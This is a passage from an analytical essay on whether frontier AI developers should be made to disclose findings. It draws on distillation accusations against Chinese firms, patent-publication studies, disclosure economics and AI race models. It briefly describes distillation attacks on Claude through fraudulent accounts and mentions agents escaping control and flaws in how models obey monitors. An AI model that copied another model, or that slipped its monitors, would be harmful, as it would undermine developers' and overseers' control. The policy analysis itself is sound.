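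Findings may well spread between AI companies without mandatory disclosure, because a small number of companies hire from the same pool of researchers. Court cases offer limited evidence of this. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, but a federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Apple has also sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, but that dispute is over consumer hardware, not AI methods (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). Apple later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

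These suits show that companies worry about departing staff, but not how much knowledge the staff take with them. A researcher can tell a new employer that an approach failed without having copied a file, and a court would rarely hear about it.

### Copying a model through its answers

There is much more evidence on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a model to reason. MiniMax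 redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by a think tank that studies technological competition, adds a later accusation against Alibaba and puts the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more. SCSP notes that these counts are the accusing company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

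In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies said it significantly shortens the time these companies need to train a frontier model. Part of their evidence is inconsistent, though. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them to improve later versions of R1, but not to train the original.

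The effect of copying is also hard to see in the overall gap between the two countries. On SCSP's approximate reading of a capability index, the best Chinese models were about 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023 and only three points behind in January 2025. The gap then grew to about nine points by November 2025, when the agencies say copying was well under way. SCSP itself warns that copying didn't necessarily cause the earlier narrowing, since Chinese engineers also made real advances.

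Distillation clearly shortens the time some information stays secret, but it requires access to the model. A rival can start copying a released model on the day it comes out, but can't copy an internal one without breaking in. A model's answers also reveal what it can do far better than they reveal how its developer trained it. Leakage that would happen anyway is therefore a reasonable justification for publishing the abilities of a public model, but a much weaker one for publishing the methods behind an internal model.

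### What a delay is worth

The earlier a developer publishes a report, the more time it can save a rival. Suppose the rival starts work on the same result the day the developer gets it, and would need *T* months to reproduce it alone. The developer publishes a report after *d* months, and the report cuts the rival's remaining work by a fraction *s*. The rival gains *s*(*T* − *d*) months if *d* is less than *T*, and nothing otherwise.

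With *T* = 6 and *s* = 0.5, immediate publication saves the rival three months of work. After a four-month delay, the rival has two months of work left, so the report saves it one.

If the same information would have leaked anyway in month *L*, before the rival had finished, the rule causes only the gain made between publication and the leak, which is *s*(*L* − *d*). The table uses the same *T* and *s*.

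| Report published after | Rival's gain with no leak | Gain caused by the rule if the secret leaks in month 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 1 month | 0 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |

A leak after 12 months, as in Mansfield's survey, would make no difference here, because the rival would have finished in month six.

All these numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out several things that could matter more than the delay. For example, it assumes that the rival is already working on the problem. If the rival would otherwise have started five months later, learning that the result is possible gains it five months, even if the report contains no method (*s* = 0). Delaying the technical details doesn't prevent this, because the news is already out.

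The formula also treats *T* as known. Suppose the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to need 3 or 12 months. A report after six months gives away nothing in the first case and three months in the second, or 1.5 months on average. Putting the average *T* of 7.5 months into the formula gives only 0.75 months. A regulator that sets a delay from the typical rival's speed will therefore underestimate the leak.

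A rival also needs time to understand a report. A rule that binds every developer gives each of them the others' reports in return for its own. This exchange helps a company in the middle of the field a lot, but it helps the leader much less, because the leader has the least to learn from the other reports and also has to reveal the most.

### When American patents became public sooner

A change in US patent law is the closest thing to an experiment on compulsory disclosure of technical information. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for a public description of the invention. Before the change, a US application could stay secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took more than three years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required the office to publish applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November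 2000. About 25 Nobel laureates opposed the change because they thought it would harm small inventors.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European "twin" for the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed the timing only for the US twin. Any difference that appeared between the twins after 2000 therefore probably came from the law rather than the quality of the invention.

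After the law, the American twins received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years and reached their first few citations 25% to 29% sooner. Patents that had been almost identical became less alike, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer companies were unknowingly working on the same thing. These estimates are probably low, because anyone could already read about the invention in the European version after 18 months.

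The effect on research spending is less certain. Firms whose patents became public about 16 months sooner than other firms' raised their research spending by 4%. In the journal version of the study, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) specified that this result is for publicly listed firms. They also revised their estimate of how much sooner all patents became public, on average, from two years to about a year and a half.

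Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, studied the same law and found the opposite. She compared firms whose inventions had usually stayed secret for more than 18 months with firms whose inventions had become public by then. The affected firms cut research spending relative to their size by 10% to 13%. The largest quarter of firms made no cuts and gained market share, while smaller firms lost market share and produced fewer patents per dollar of research.

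The two studies sort firms differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hegde and colleagues used the delays in each firm's fields of technology, which a firm can't easily control. Valentine used each firm's own record, which also depends on where and how it chose to file. She got similar results from several other analyses, including one that used European firms for comparison. The law also took effect just as the dot-com bubble burst, though Valentine found the same pattern after excluding high-technology firms. Because two careful studies found opposite effects on total research spending, any claim about that spending is much less reliable than the finding that ideas spread faster.

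The average could also combine opposite effects on different firms. Kim (2019) separated these effects in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* and found that firms innovated more when the law let them read rivals' patents sooner, and less when it exposed their own plans. Firms with the most to lose reworded their patents to make them less informative. AI developers required to publish their findings would have the same reason to write vaguely.

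Some inventors gained from revealing their work. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that after the law took effect, biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner, because publication let potential buyers see them.

But patent holders had less to lose from publishing because they still owned what they revealed. The law let them claim royalties for use between publication and grant, as long as the final claims were substantially the same as the published ones. An AI company that had to publish a training method would usually have no such protection, and it would struggle to prove that a competitor had used the method inside a private data centre. The benefits of faster diffusion probably carry over to AI, but the patent studies are likely to understate how much the disclosing company would lose. They also don't show what would happen if findings were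 released within a day, because they cover publication after 18 months, which is longer than most estimates of a lead in AI.

### Compulsory company accounts

Disclosure can discourage innovation even when it contains no technical details. The European Union requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements and a management report, but lets each country exempt smaller private firms from most of this. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used the differences between countries' exemptions to compare how much firms innovated under different disclosure requirements. For example, an industry full of mid-sized firms might face nearly full disclosure in one country and very little in another.

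When 10% more of an industry's firms had to report, the share of firms that innovated was about 5% lower. Total spending on innovation in the industry did not fall, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spent more. Big companies apparently learned from the accounts which small markets were profitable. The researchers ran another test with more than 20,000 firms in Germany, which didn't enforce its reporting rules until 2007. Total innovation spending there fell in the affected local markets, mainly in niches with only one or two firms.

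Frontier AI laws would reverse part of this pattern because they put the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A start-up wouldn't have to show its accounts or test results to a much larger rival. But a developer that is far ahead would, despite its size, be in the same position as a German firm that was alone in its niche, giving information away with no close competitor to learn from.

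Disclosure also benefits investors and customers, which could offset some of a developer's losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised information about AI systems would help insurers, auditors and buyers price risk. They value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, *E* − *λσ*, where *σ* is the spread of possible outcomes and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes risk. For example, if a hospital expects an AI system to save it $10 million, with *σ* = $12 million and *λ* = 0.5, the system is worth $4 million to it. If test results convinced the hospital that the spread was only $6 million, the value would rise to $7 million.

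That gives a developer with a safe product a reason to publish its test results but not its training methods. Breuer and colleagues found that reporting made it easier for firms to raise money, but this did not make up for what competitors learned. The largest AI companies have raised enormous sums without publishing their methods, so this benefit would probably be small for them.

### A race in which safety costs speed

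These studies count innovation as a benefit. If the technology is dangerous, disclosure's effect on safety may matter more than its effect on innovation. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

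Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

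In this model, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With full enmity and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a published method cuts the lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%, so competitive leakage is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

The researchers compared situations in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. They concluded that danger generally increases as teams know more. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

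| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e* = 1, maximum 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has less reason to take risks. But an AI company knows roughly how good its own models are, and a law can't undo that, so a disclosure rule can only move companies from the middle column towards the last one. That move makes no difference in the top row, lowers the danger in the next and raises it in the bottom row. The model's best-known conclusion is therefore weak evidence against disclosure rules.

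### Close races and wide gaps

Averages also don't show what happens in a particular race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled a similar choice between safety and performance, where a disaster harms everyone. In their model, the team that performs best has a better chance of winning but isn't certain to. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

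Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the danger. If the teams learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing the race, and the follower has little to gain from taking reckless risks to catch up. If they learn that they are nearly even, both have a reason to neglect safety.

A regulator that tried to exploit this by publishing capability scores only when the gap is wide would succeed once at most, because companies would soon take silence as a sign that the race was close. Publishing on a fixed schedule avoids that signal but will sometimes reveal a close race. Confidential reports avoid the problem, provided they don't leak, because the regulator can learn that two companies are nearly level and watch their safety work more closely without telling either of them. Neither model includes a regulator, so neither can show how well this would work.

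Both models also treat precautions only as a disadvantage in the race. In practice, an unsafe product can lose customers, and a developer whose agents run out of control can't use them for its own research. Companies also release one model after another and can respond to each other's behaviour, so the race has no single finishing line. Some disclosures change the trade-off between safety and speed. If a company publishes a more efficient way to monitor agents, every team can have the same safety while losing less speed, even in a very close race. The models are most useful for showing why a rule should treat information about a company's position in the race differently from information about safety techniques.

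### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Race models leave out people who would misuse the technology without building it themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers these people. It argues that publishing a dangerous result improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers, and that this balance varies by field.

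Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on what attackers already know or would soon discover, since publishing that gives them nothing new. It also depends on how well each group can understand and apply the result. Publication helps defenders most if many of them will work on a fix, a good fix exists, and it can reach everyone at risk without much cost.

Software flaws often meet these conditions, so security researchers tend to favour disclosure. Even for software flaws, though, immediate publication led to earlier attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply borrowing software security's habits, because AI often exploits weaknesses in people or institutions. Nobody can correct voters' belief in a fake video overnight, the way a software company can patch a million computers.

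Their reasoning is from 2020, and AI has since changed some of the facts it relied on. Models can now explain a technical paper to an unskilled reader and help turn it into working code, so many more attackers can use what they read. Defenders have the same help, but they benefit fully only when the slow part of defence is finding the fix, and much less when it is replacing equipment or stockpiling vaccines.

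The small number of frontier developers also weakens the case for publication in one respect. If only five companies need to know about a flaw in how models obey their monitors, a regulator can tell all five in a day without telling attackers. But if a flaw affects thousands of businesses using open-weight models, the regulator has no list of whom to contact, and a public warning may be the only way to reach them.

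### Openness now and openness later

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that openness can be good in the short term and bad later. Copying an idea doesn't use it up, so publishing existing methods lets more people benefit from them and usually makes society better off. He worries about the period when somebody is close to building an AI far more capable than people. By then, openness would have narrowed the gap between the leading teams, and a team without a clear lead can't pause to make its system safe without being overtaken.

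Bostrom doesn't conclude that secrecy is always safer in the long run. Openness makes it harder for a small group to take control of a powerful technology, and it lets outside researchers help make it safe. He separates openness about scientific results, code and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Sharing safety techniques looks good over both periods, while sharing the methods that make models more capable has the most uncertain long-term effect.

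This distinction matters because the value of a month of lead varies, which the delay formula misses. If nobody needs to stop, a report that gives a rival three months mostly moves profits from one company to another. But suppose a developer is six months ahead and needs to stop for five months to make a dangerous new model safe. Before the report, it could stop and still finish first. The report cuts its lead to three months, so if it stops for five, its rival will finish first.
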